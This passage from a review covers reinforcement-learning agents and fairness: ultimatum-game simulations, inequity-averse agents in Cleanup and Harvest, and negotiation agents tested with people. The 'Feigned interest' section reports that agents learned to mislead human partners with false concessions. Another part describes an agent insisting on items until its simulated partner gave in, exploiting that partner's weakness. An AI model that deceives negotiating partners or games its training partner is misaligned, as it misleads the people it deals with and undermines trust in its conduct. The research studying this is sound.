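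In two other games, the same rule moves quickly towards the selfish equilibrium, as people do. In one of them, several buyers bid for an object from a single seller, who ends up with nearly all the gains. This success across games supports the learning account, but Fehr and Schmidt's model can also produce equal splits in some games and very unequal ones in others.

A more serious limitation is that the simulations began with people's actual offers and rejections, so they show how play changes with experience but not why people offered half in the first round or why anyone refused an offer.

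### Agents that remember the last round

Recent studies mostly use Q-learning, the table-based method described earlier. An agent in state s that takes action a and receives a payoff of π updates its estimate by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − λ)·Q(s, a) + λ·(π + γ·max Q(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate λ determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ is the weight on future payoffs, from 0 for an agent that ignores the future to almost 1 for a very patient one.

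In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the same two agents play each other in every round. Proposers offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and responders set their minimum acceptable offer at one of the same three values. The state is the previous round's offer and minimum, which gives nine states, and the reward is the agent's own payoff. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, agents chose 0.5 about 85 percent of the time and 0.3 in most other cases. The results were similar whether the agents swapped roles every round, received them at random or kept the same ones.

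Fair splits dominated only when λ was small and γ was large. With γ = 0.1, the agents settled on 0.3, and with λ = 0.9, their choices became unstable. At λ = 0.12 and γ = 0.6, fair and selfish outcomes were about equally common.

A rough calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose a responder can accept 0.3 forever, or refuse once and receive 0.5 from the next round on. With a discount factor of γ, accepting is worth 0.3/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth γ × 0.5/(1 − γ), so refusing is worth more when γ is above 0.6, which is about where the simulations split evenly. If the low offer is 0.45, the threshold rises to 0.9, and Zheng and colleagues found an even split with that offer at γ = 0.9. In these simulations, then, the responder gives up money now to get better offers from the same partner later.

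Refusing low offers benefits the responder only if the proposer gives in soon enough. With γ = 0.9, a proposer used to having offers of 0.3 accepted values that offer at 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7, and values offering half at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After a refusal, the estimate for the low offer falls to (1 − λ) × 7 + λ × 0.9 × 5, or 7 − 2.5λ, so a single refusal makes the proposer switch to half only if λ is above 0.8. At λ = 0.1 the switch takes 16 refusals, but the responder benefits only if it takes four or fewer, because 0.9⁴ × 5 is 3.28 and 0.9⁵ × 5 is 2.95, less than the 3 that accepting is worth. A pair that has settled on 0.3 therefore tends to stay there. The pairs that reach half do so early, while their estimates are still changing.

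The simulations differ from experiments with people in several ways. Failed deals took about 60,000 rounds to disappear, and Zheng and colleagues measured the final outcome after 100 million, whereas people in an ultimatum experiment often play ten rounds or fewer. The agents also had no option between the low offer and half, so they could not settle on 0.4. Proposers could see the responder's minimum even after a successful deal, which human proposers normally can't.

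In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) kept the roles fixed and let the proposer see only its own previous offer. Agents that maximized their own payoffs then always ended up at 0.3, even with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. So the fair outcome depended on what the proposer could observe as well as on patience.

Fairness has also appeared in other designs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which agents on a grid could raise, lower or keep their current offers and minimums. The agents reached fairer outcomes than imitators did, and again did best when they valued both past experience and future rewards.

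In an earlier example, *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) trained two neural networks to bargain over several issues. One network made offers and the other decided whether to accept them. If they reached no deal before the deadline, both received −1. At first the responding network accepted almost any offer. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it began to let negotiations fail, both scores dropped sharply, and the other network then offered more. Chang compares this to a threat that a rational player would not carry out, but the responding network did carry it out during training, and its later payoffs improved. The Q-learning responders likewise take losses early that lead to higher payoffs later.

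### Putting fairness into the reward

The main version of Zhang and colleagues' model gives agents two aims. Besides its own payoff, each agent receives a bonus r whenever both players earn the same. It keeps a separate table of estimates for each aim and chooses the action with the highest value of

(1 − ω)·Q(payoff) + ω·Q(fairness),

where ω is the weight on fairness.

| Model | What the agents see | Reward | Usual offer |
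|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Last offer and minimum | Own payoff | Half, if patient and slow to forget |
| Zhang and colleagues, main version | Last offer and minimum | Own payoff and a bonus for equality | Half |
| Zhang and colleagues, limited view | The proposer sees only its last offer | Own payoff | 0.3 |

Apart from random exploration, proposers always offered half when the bonus was 0.2 and ω was at least 0.5. This is unsurprising, since they were rewarded for equal outcomes. The result shows that the agents can learn fairness when designers build it into the reward, but it does not show that fairness arises without such a reward.

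Most responders demanded at least half at ω = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, but at ω = 0.5 most would accept 0.3. Zhang and colleagues call the responders at ω = 0.5 forgiving. When proposers nearly always offer half, a responder that would accept less gives up almost nothing and avoids losing the occasional deal when an offer is lower.

The bonus also differs from a human dislike of unfairness in that agents receive it when both players earn zero. At ω = 1, where only the bonus counts, responders therefore set minimums of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 about equally often. Those that chose 0.8 refused equal splits, which no responder under Fehr and Schmidt's formula would do.

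Zhang and colleagues also gave the bonus only to responders, again with proposers that saw only their own last offer. As the weight of the bonus rose, proposers raised their offers from 0.3 to 0.5, even though their only reward was their own payoff. They had learned to expect refusals of low offers.

### Can learning replace a taste for fairness?

Fehr and Schmidt explain rejections by what responders want, while Gale and colleagues explain them by what responders have learned. Gale and colleagues regard much of what people say afterwards about fairness as rationalization. They cite a bargaining experiment in which Binmore and others initially steered groups towards different splits. By the end, the split people called fair was close to the one their group had reached.

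The learning account does not easily explain why people refuse money from a stranger in a single round, since they have had no chance to learn from the game. Gale and colleagues reply that these people bring habits from daily life, where refusing a poor offer can build a reputation for toughness or mean looking for a better deal elsewhere. On this view, responders' anger is part of the habit.

This reply is plausible, but it changes what the theory explains. In a single round, a habit of giving up money when a stranger offers too little has much the same effect as a taste for fairness. Learning might explain where that taste came from, but anyone predicting people's choices would still have to account for it.

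Results from the impunity game make the reply less convincing. If people learned to refuse low offers because refusing changes how others treat them, they should refuse less often when the proposer will never find out. In the experiments described earlier, people refused about as often whether or not the proposer would find out.

Rejections by experienced players are less of a problem for the learning account. In Gale and colleagues' model, rejections almost vanish in the long run, but experienced players in real experiments, including the one in Cologne, often continue to reject offers. However, Gale and colleagues point out that experiments usually observe players who are still learning, and under Roth and Erev's rule, responders can learn slowly. Someone who receives one or two low offers in ten rounds has little chance to learn to accept them. A sharper test would give responders many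 low offers. Payoff-driven learners should gradually start to accept them, while people with a stable dislike of inequality should keep rejecting them.

Responders' reactions to intentions are harder to explain with these models. In the mini-ultimatum games, responders refused the same 8/2 split far more often when the proposer had passed up an equal split. A learner that tracks only offers and payoffs would refuse it equally often in both cases.

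Defenders could answer that refusing helps people in daily life when the other person can do better next time, but not when the other person has no choice, so people may learn a different habit for each case. A model could represent this by including the proposer's alternatives in the state. But none of the models above does so, and a theorist who can freely choose which everyday habits a game triggers can explain almost any result. Gale and colleagues make a similar complaint about theories of fairness, but they admit that their own theory is not easy to refute either.

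Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that behavioural experiments have not yet tested the basic principles of these reinforcement-learning models well enough, and that other learning rules may fit the same data. Learning explains well how offers change over repeated rounds and why they need not collapse. It explains less well why people refuse offers in the first round or when nobody will know, and why they refuse more often when the proposer had a fairer option.

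### When these agents meet people

Reward-maximizing agents that learn to make sizeable offers to their training partners may still offer people too little. A proposer from Gale and colleagues' main simulations offers 22.5 percent of the sum, far above the selfish prediction, and its partners almost always accept. A person with the average α would refuse that offer, because her minimum is about 24 percent.

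A patient Q-learning agent that has settled on half would do better with people, who almost always accept that offer. But it learned to offer half because refusing low offers got its partner better ones in later rounds. Suppose a developer retrains the agents for a marketplace where each customer appears only once, and therefore sets the discount factor γ close to zero. Refusing no longer increases the simulated responders' return, so they accept 0.3 and the proposers learn to offer it. Many people would still refuse low offers in that marketplace, even though they will never meet the agent again.

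## Simulations of agents built to dislike inequality

Zhang and colleagues' bonus for equal splits made proposers in the ultimatum game offer half. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, had already built Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality into agents that played thousand-step games with no explicit offers. Groups of these agents often cooperated where reward-maximizing agents failed to. But the groups included no people, so the results don't show how the agents would do with human partners.

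### Turning the formula into a reward

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares what players earn, which causes a problem in a long game because players can earn the same amount at different times. If two agents each eat one apple a few steps apart, comparing their earnings at each step would put first one agent ahead and then the other, although they end up equal.

Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals of recent rewards, called traces. The trace of agent j at step t is

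eⱼ(t) = γλ·eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is the agent's reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that makes old rewards fade faster. In a group of N, agent i learns from the reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1)·Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1)·Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0),

with each sum taken over the other agents. Every agent can see everyone's trace at every step.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used similar traces that kept 97.5 percent of their value from one step to the next. Eating an apple adds 1 to an agent's trace, of which 0.78 remains after ten steps and 0.08 after 100.

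Hughes and colleagues loosely call the aversion to being ahead guilt and the aversion to being behind envy. They tested the two separately.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Five agents move around a grid, and each sees only the area near it. They earn 1 for each apple they eat.

In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste keeps building up in the water, and an agent earns nothing while removing it, as the others eat apples. Cleanup resembles the public goods game, except that agents contribute time instead of money.

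In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. An empty spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5 percent chance of producing a new one at each step. The chance falls to 2 percent with two apples nearby, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1, but the patch never grows back for anyone.

In both games, agents can fire a beam that, when it hits, takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. In the laboratory experiments described earlier, each unit spent on punishment typically removed three or four from the target, so these agents give up far less than people did to impose the same fine.

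### Guilt in one game, envy in the other

Ordinary reward-maximizing agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-type agents earned a lot, with two of them regularly removing large amounts of waste. A guilt-type agent that is ahead quickly learns by trial and error to shrink its lead by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Envy did not help, because the fines an envious agent can impose on free-riders do not make cleaning more attractive.

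In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly even when all five agents had it, while a single envy-type agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable. That agent fined others that got ahead by eating too much. The group then ate many more apples but lost much of the gain to fines, as groups of people often do in short punishment experiments.

The envious agent has reason to fine others even if it expects nobody to change their behavior. If α is 5, each unit by which it trails one of the four others lowers its reward by 5/4 = 1.25 per step. Suppose nobody is behind the agent and it fines the leader. It loses 1 directly and another 3.75 from falling one unit further behind the other three, for a total of 4.75. But it is no longer behind the leader, so it gains immediately if the leader was more than 4.75 / 1.25 = 3.8 units ahead.

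Hughes and colleagues then delayed the inequality penalty, so that the guilt or envy signal came some time after the event that caused it. The benefit disappeared in both games, which is good evidence that the penalty works through its timing. Overharvesting brings reward immediately but does its damage later, and a learning agent has difficulty connecting the two. A penalty for being ahead, or a fine from another agent that is behind, arrives while the agent is still overharvesting.

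However, guilt resolved Cleanup only when a large proportion of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". Their theoretical argument helps explain why. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. Guilt subtracts β(d − c), multiplied by the share of the group that cooperates, from the defector's reward. Cooperating is therefore better only if β times that share is above 1. A defector feels little guilt when few others cooperate.

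The same condition implies that β must be above 1, which is higher than Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible for people. In the public goods game, a β of 0.6 was enough because withholding a contribution immediately cost the others money. Here the others' losses come later, so at first the defector's lead over them is no bigger than its gain.

### Comparing the agents with people

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. The table shows what these values would mean in one-shot games, next to the human averages that Nunnari and Pozzi found.

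| | Agents | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| α (being behind) | 5 | 0.467 |
| Smallest share accepted in the ultimatum game | 45% | 24% |
| β (being ahead) | 0.05 | 0.331 |
| Predicted gift in the dictator game | Nothing | Nothing |

On these numbers, the agents have a far higher weight on envy (α) than people do, and a much lower weight on guilt. The most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's table have an α of only 4.

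An agent that learned to make offers to such responders could still do fairly well with people. It would offer 46 out of 100, since its training partners would refuse 45. All the responders in Fehr and Schmidt's table would accept 46, so the agent would earn 54, only 6 less than the best response to them would earn. But it would do well because its training partners' envy was exaggerated, and it would have learned nothing about human responders.

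The comparison carries a parameter from one setting to another, and the same number means different things in the two. In a one-shot game, a player suffers from an unequal result once. Hughes and colleagues' agents pay for the same lead at every step until it fades. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.05 eats one apple while nobody else eats any. If the traces fade as slowly as Wang and colleagues' did, and the agent uses their discount factor of 0.99, its guilt adds up to

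0.05 × (1 + 0.965 + 0.965² + …) ≈ 1.4.

The apple was worth 1, so the agent would have been better off leaving it. The penalty shrinks if others eat soon afterwards, but a β of 0.05 per step can still act like a β above 1 over the whole game. By the same calculation, an α of 5 can act like an α of about 140, and a responder with an α that high would reject almost any offer below half.

The agents' guilt might be weaker or stronger than people's, depending on how we convert the numbers. Neither conversion gives the values found in people, which is unsurprising because Hughes and colleagues tried many values and kept those that worked best.

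### What the design leaves out

The penalty depends only on traces, so intentions don't affect it. An agent that is ahead because it started next to a dense patch attracts as much envy as one that got ahead by stripping a patch bare. In the mini-ultimatum games, an agent built to dislike inequality in this way would ignore what else the proposer could have offered, which mattered a great deal to people.

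Excuses don't matter either, because the agents always know how everyone is doing and have no reputation or self-image to protect.

Giving each group its own α and β could represent differences in how much societies mind inequality, but it would not reproduce the behavior of the students in Muscat and Riyadh who fined full contributors. An inequity-averse agent that fines an equal makes itself worse off, as in the public goods game, and the loss is greater here because the beam puts it 49 units ahead of its target. Envious agents fine whoever is ahead, so they would rarely fine an agent that has been cleaning, which is usually behind.

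The agents also need to see everyone's rewards. This assumption is harmless in laboratory games, where players usually see each other's earnings, but it is a serious limitation elsewhere. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, point out that people cannot broadcast how rewarding an experience is for them, and that companies may want to keep their agents' rewards private.

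Finally, the formula does not predict what a partner will do. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents respond to outcomes rather than predictions, which causes problems when outcomes depend heavily on chance. When such an agent meets a person, it has a preference about how to divide the earnings but no forecast of what that person will refuse or punish.

### The case for the design

These omissions matter less if the aim is to explain human cooperation. Hughes and colleagues wanted to find out which individual tendencies help groups cooperate, as well as to build agents that share them. A simplified preference may be better than a realistic one for explaining cooperation, because its effects are easier to see. The experiment with delayed penalties also showed that a dislike of inequality can change what an agent is able to learn, in addition to its preferences. Fehr and Schmidt's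 one-shot games could not have revealed this effect on learning.

The agents also reproduced some human behaviour that they were not designed to reproduce in detail. Hughes and colleagues made three small games in which two agents sit in separate rooms and one has a button. In the first, modelled on the dictator game, one agent starts with all the apples and can send its uneaten apples to the other. In the second, the richer agent can give the poorer one extra apples without giving up any of its own. In the third, the poorer agent can destroy the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents have no reason to press these buttons. Guilt-type agents pressed the first two significantly more often than selfish agents did, and envy-type agents pressed the third.

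The first result is the most interesting because the agent could only lose apples by pressing that button. A one-shot dictator with a β of 0.05 would never give anything away. If these agents had a similar β, their gifts suggest that guilt builds up over many steps, as in the calculation above.

Still, this only shows that the agents depart from selfishness in the same direction as people. How much people give in a dictator game depends on who is watching and what else the dictator could do, and Hughes and colleagues did not vary either. Adding an option to take from the other player, as List did, would have been a harder test.

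### Preferences that agents evolve or learn

Several later projects replaced parts of this design. Of the agents described below, only those with a social value orientation have played with people. Researchers tested the rest only in simulation, although one team compared its agents with recorded human choices.

Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to set the agents' preferences. Each agent had one neural network that chose its actions and a much smaller one that turned everyone's recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent. When each agent had its own reward network, selection favoured selfish networks, and the group did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks. When all five players shared a reward network that was selected based on the whole group's reward, they did as well as agents with the hand-built dislike of inequality.

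The evolved preferences also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value others' rewards, while Harvest seemed to require something more complicated. This gives some reason to doubt that solving such games will lead to human preferences, because evolution selected whatever preferences suited each game, and neither game included people.

Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that don't need to see one another's rewards. The agents see who fines whom and learn to predict which behaviour the group will punish. They earn a bonus for fining someone when the group would do the same, and lose reward when it would not. This makes early habits spread. In a game about planting berries, half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and everyone did better if they all planted one colour. Groups with learned norms coordinated better, but some settled on blue, which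 nobody preferred.

This approach captures the differences between societies better than any choice of α and β, because identical agents can end up with different norms, including bad ones. It may even produce something like antisocial punishment. The agents did well in the long run only if their predictions stopped changing early in training. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest this may be because random fines on cooperators otherwise teach the group to punish cooperation. In principle, such an agent could also learn from human sanctions, such as drivers honking their horns. It would need data from the people it was going to meet, since a norm that arose among copies of itself could be quite different from theirs.

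### Unequal agents and hidden rewards

A dislike of inequality can backfire when agents start out unequal. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Harvest with ten agents, half earning 1.5 per apple and half earning 0.5. The poorer agents could not catch up by cooperating. Those with Hughes and colleagues' reward were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. In another design that rewards equality, the poorer agents attacked the richer ones, which reduced the gap without making anyone better off.

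Demir and colleagues got better results by comparing each agent's earnings with its own best and worst so far. Under this measure, it is fair for an agent with better opportunities to keep more. People may disagree, and they may also care whether the advantage was earned, as List's dictators seemed to.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) designed agents that don't need to know other agents' rewards. Each agent learns the value of its own experiences, observes what happens to the others and estimates how much it would have earned in their place. The method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines concern for others with concern for equality, still needs other agents' actual rewards.

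Mohamed and colleagues also reran Hughes and colleagues' agent, with poor results. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, the group's average return was −1,935. Each fine lowers the group's return by 51, so the agents must have fined one another at least 38 times per episode on average. In Cleanup, agents with a strong aversion to being ahead stopped eating apples, as the arithmetic above suggests they might. The learning algorithm and group size were different, so this was not an exact replication, but it shows that the original success depends on details of the setup.

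Mohamed and colleagues' own inequity-averse agents did much better in Cleanup, where each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. These agents compared expected future rewards as well as past ones, so an agent that had just cleaned did not appear worse off. But considering future rewards became a handicap when the agents could see only part of the map, and cooperation collapsed. In another test, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did, and no version of the agents took this into account when sharing. An agent that judges a person's situation by its own rewards could also overlook how much that person values something.

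### Taking the strength of guilt from human data

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the strength of guilt from human data rather than pick a value themselves. The data came from an existing experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner too, and regularly rated their happiness. A partner's bad luck lowered participants' happiness by an estimated 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah then trained agents on a similar task, with a guilt penalty equal to the partner's losses from a gamble multiplied by 1.118.

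| Guilt weight | How often agents chose the safe option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People | 48.4% |

The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −13 to 16, and 1.118 cannot be distinguished from 0 or 5 with these data. The estimate is measured in points on a happiness scale but used as a multiplier for lost money, and there is no reason why the two should be equal. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents only once at each weight. The experiment shows that some guilt weight can reproduce an average human choice in this task, but not that they found that weight by measuring guilt.

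### Social value orientation, and a test with people

Social value orientation is a psychologist's measure of how someone likes to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. An agent's actual angle at any moment is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

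and it loses reward in proportion to the distance between θ and its target. A target of 0° means that it wants everything for itself, 45° that it wants an equal division, and 90° that it wants everything to go to the others.

McKee and colleagues trained agents in populations of 30, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches. In the table, an equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same amount, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

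| Targets in the population | Harvest: group return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent wanted the rewards to go to others, a few agents did most of the eating. Mixed populations shared more evenly and did best in Cleanup. Agents that wanted equality earned almost nothing in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues compare these agents to inequity-averse ones, yet Hughes and colleagues' guilt-type agents had solved that game. Hughes and colleagues had kept the same five agents together, so each could settle into a role. An agent that meets different partners in every episode cannot count on someone else to clean, and neither could an agent that meets people.

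Training with varied partners may also teach an agent to adapt. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to respond to others with a range of social value orientations. In some situations these agents coped better with unfamiliar artificial partners, apparently because they had learned to adjust their play to each partner.

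*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested agents with people in Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. After training against copies of themselves, agents with a target of 0° took every coin they could, while those with a target of 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

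In three studies, 501 people played with these agents for money. They found the 45° agents much warmer and preferred them as partners. In the third study, each person played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each additional point of warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that they would choose the agent again, and warmth predicted this choice better than their earnings did.

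Some people took advantage of the 45° agents and felt bad about it. One wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." Another was so angry with a selfish agent that they wanted to delete its code.

The human players could not pay to fine the agent, so the game could not test whether they would have punished it at a cost to themselves. The researchers also focused on what people thought of the agents, and did not estimate how much each agent could have earned by responding optimally to people. But people could choose to play alone, a risk the selfish agents had never faced in training, where their partners could not leave.

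## Trials of negotiation agents with people

In Coins, people could leave a selfish agent but not punish it. Walking away from a negotiation also punishes the agent, because both sides lose when talks fail. Several research teams have built agents that bargain in written English and measured how often people agree to a deal with them.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues ran the best-known of these trials (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Two players exchange messages to divide a pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 points to each. A hat may be worth 5 points to one player and 2 to the other, so there is room for trades, but the players can never both score 10. When one player signals a deal, each separately enters what they think they agreed, and both score zero if the entries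 conflict. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The pairs reached a deal 80.1 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the workers by predicting each word of a dialogue from the words before it and the player's values. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

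Two methods made the agent pursue points. The first was reinforcement learning, in which a copy of the imitator held 4,086 practice conversations and became more likely to use words that had led to above-average scores. The second was planning during the conversation, in which the agent drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five ways the dialogue could continue after each candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score.

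The table shows how the agents did with the imitator and with people. Failed talks count as zero.

| Agent | Score with imitator | Deals with imitator | Score with people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

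The agent with both methods has a generalization gap of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the gap comes from its making fewer deals with people than with the imitator. Its deals with people were also worth slightly less to it (8.0 points against 8.8). Its regret against people is at least 0.6 points, because the agent that only planned earned 5.2 points against them.

The agent still outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, which would count as success if the aim were to beat them. But the failed deals lowered both sides' scores. The agent and its partners earned 8.8 points combined, compared with 10.5 for the plain imitator and its partners.

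Lewis and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents' aggressive bargaining. The reward-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. That worked on the agent trained to imitate people, but people often walked away with nothing rather than give in, which resembles rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game.

### A practice partner that gave in

The agent practiced against a fixed copy of the imitator, a model of people built from thousands of human dialogues, although the paper calls this method self-play. The researchers kept the copy fixed because the agents' language drifted away from English when both sides learned. The failure therefore shows that the model of people did not capture human refusal, rather than showing what happens when agents train only with other reward maximizers.

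One likely reason is that the imitator had seen few partners as stubborn as the agent became, so it had little evidence of how people react to repeated demands. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same weakness in its imitator, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people got annoyed.

The imitator's method of choosing words may have made it even more compliant. Lewis and colleagues used a setting that favours likely words by, in effect, squaring each word's probability and then rescaling. Suppose people agree 40 percent of the time, always by writing "deal", and make a counteroffer 60 percent of the time, in six equally common wordings that each start with a different word. Squaring gives 0.16 for "deal" and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the counteroffers combined, so the imitator would agree 73 percent of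 the time.

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) reproduced the reward-driven training on the same game with a simulated partner, and their agent learned to exploit this weakness. Judged by score alone, which rose from 3.75 to 7.61, the agent looked like a much better negotiator, but the number of different messages it used across the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. It had learned to insist on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in.

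### Feigned interest

The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* also learned to mislead. In one dialogue, an agent valued each of two hats at 5 points and everything else at zero. It began by asking for the hats and four books. When the person refused, it pretended to compromise by giving up the books and kept the hats. The agent got a perfect score of 10, and the person got 6.

Nobody programmed this tactic. People in the original dialogues were generally honest, so an agent that only imitated them would seldom mislead, but an agent that plans chooses messages by the points it expects them to earn. It can mislead without representing what its partner believes, as long as partners in its simulated conversations agree more readily after a concession, including one that gives up nothing the agent values.

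Someone who doesn't know the agent's values cannot tell a false concession from a real one, so this tactic may succeed where a repeated demand would drive the person away. More noticeably, the agent sometimes opened a message with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which people found frustrating.

### Training for equal outcomes

He et al. trained some agents to maximize their own score and others to minimize the gap between the two players' scores. All of them practised against a fixed agent trained by imitation and received a reward of −1 when talks failed. Some agents learned to choose individual words. Others learned to choose among a few types of move, such as making an offer or insisting on one, and a separate program then found a suitable sentence. The table shows how the agents did with people in the game of books, hats and balls.

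| Agent | Deals | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (for comparison) | 78% | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Own score, chooses words | 33% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Own score, chooses moves | 38% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Equality, chooses words | 79% | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Equality, chooses moves | 77% | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The agents trained for equality earned more for themselves than the agents trained to maximize their own score. Bad English explains part of the difference, since the score-maximizing agent that chose words often repeated a single sentence. But the agents that chose moves wrote more naturally, and the score-maximizing one still reached a deal only 38 percent of the time.

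The team also had people haggle with its agents over used goods from the classified-ads website Craigslist. An agent's utility was 1 at its own target price and 0 halfway to the other side's target. The selfish move-choosing agent got its target price on average when it made a deal, but it made one in only 22 percent of talks. If failed talks count as −1, as they did in training, it averaged 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. The imitator it had started from averaged −0.11 by the same measure, so training to maximize this reward had made the agent worse at earning it from people.

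Rewarding equality therefore reduced the harm from a poor partner model in the first game without improving the model, but it did not reliably produce equal outcomes. In the Craigslist negotiations, the two agents trained for equality averaged utilities of −0.62 and −0.28, so people got the better deals. An agent can also make concessions without valuing equality. In the first game, one agent followed a hand-written rule for trading away items its partner seemed to want, and both it and its human partners earned 5.2 points.

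### Self-play with a language model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein used true self-play on the same game. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues in which a player scored above average. They repeated this for up to ten rounds and used no human dialogues in the main experiments.

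The model's score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. After ten rounds, it reached agreement in 96.4 percent of games with its copy and 76.5 percent of games with people. The rate with people matches the 2017 imitator's and is close to the 80.1 percent for pairs of people.

Most of this improvement came from learning to follow the rules. Before training, the model often invented items, contradicted itself or entered impossible divisions, and it reached a deal with people in only 13.3 percent of games. Dividing its scores by its agreement rates gives roughly 6 points per completed deal both before and after training. Liao and colleagues confirm this by showing that the number of training rounds had a correlation of 0.29 with the score with people across all games, but −0.04 across games that ended in a deal.

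The remaining difference between 96.4 and 76.5 percent is poor evidence that people rejected unfair offers. Some people didn't read the model's longer messages to the end and entered the wrong division. Such problems seem to have been common. In a cooperative version of the game, both players received the sum of their two scores, so neither had a selfish or envious reason to refuse a deal, yet 36 percent of games with people still failed after training.

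In a strictly competitive version, where each player's reward was their own score minus the other's, the model failed with people for a reason unrelated to fairness. It had learned to enter the items that its opponent should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both did this could agree, but in early tests about 95 percent of games with people ended without a deal.

Self-play scores can also hide a decline in performance with people. In another experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on games played by GPT-4. After two rounds of self-play, it scored 5.8 both with a copy of itself and with people. After a third round, it scored 5.6 with its copy but 3.6 with people.

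After self-play, the share of this model's messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27 to 6 percent, so by this measure the model did not become more deceptive. The measure covers lies about point values, impossible proposals and broken agreements. It could miss feigned interest, such as asking for a book that is worth nothing to the model, because the request is not a false statement.

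### Trials with newer models

Recent language models can follow the rules without special training, so their trials are a better test of bargaining. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 bargain with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. Each side had a private fallback, the payoff it would get if talks failed. The surplus is the value a deal creates beyond the two fallbacks combined.

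| Task | Talks | Deals | Students' share of surplus | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 89 | 92.1% | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Terms of a job offer | 55 | 92.7% | 53.8% | 46.2% |

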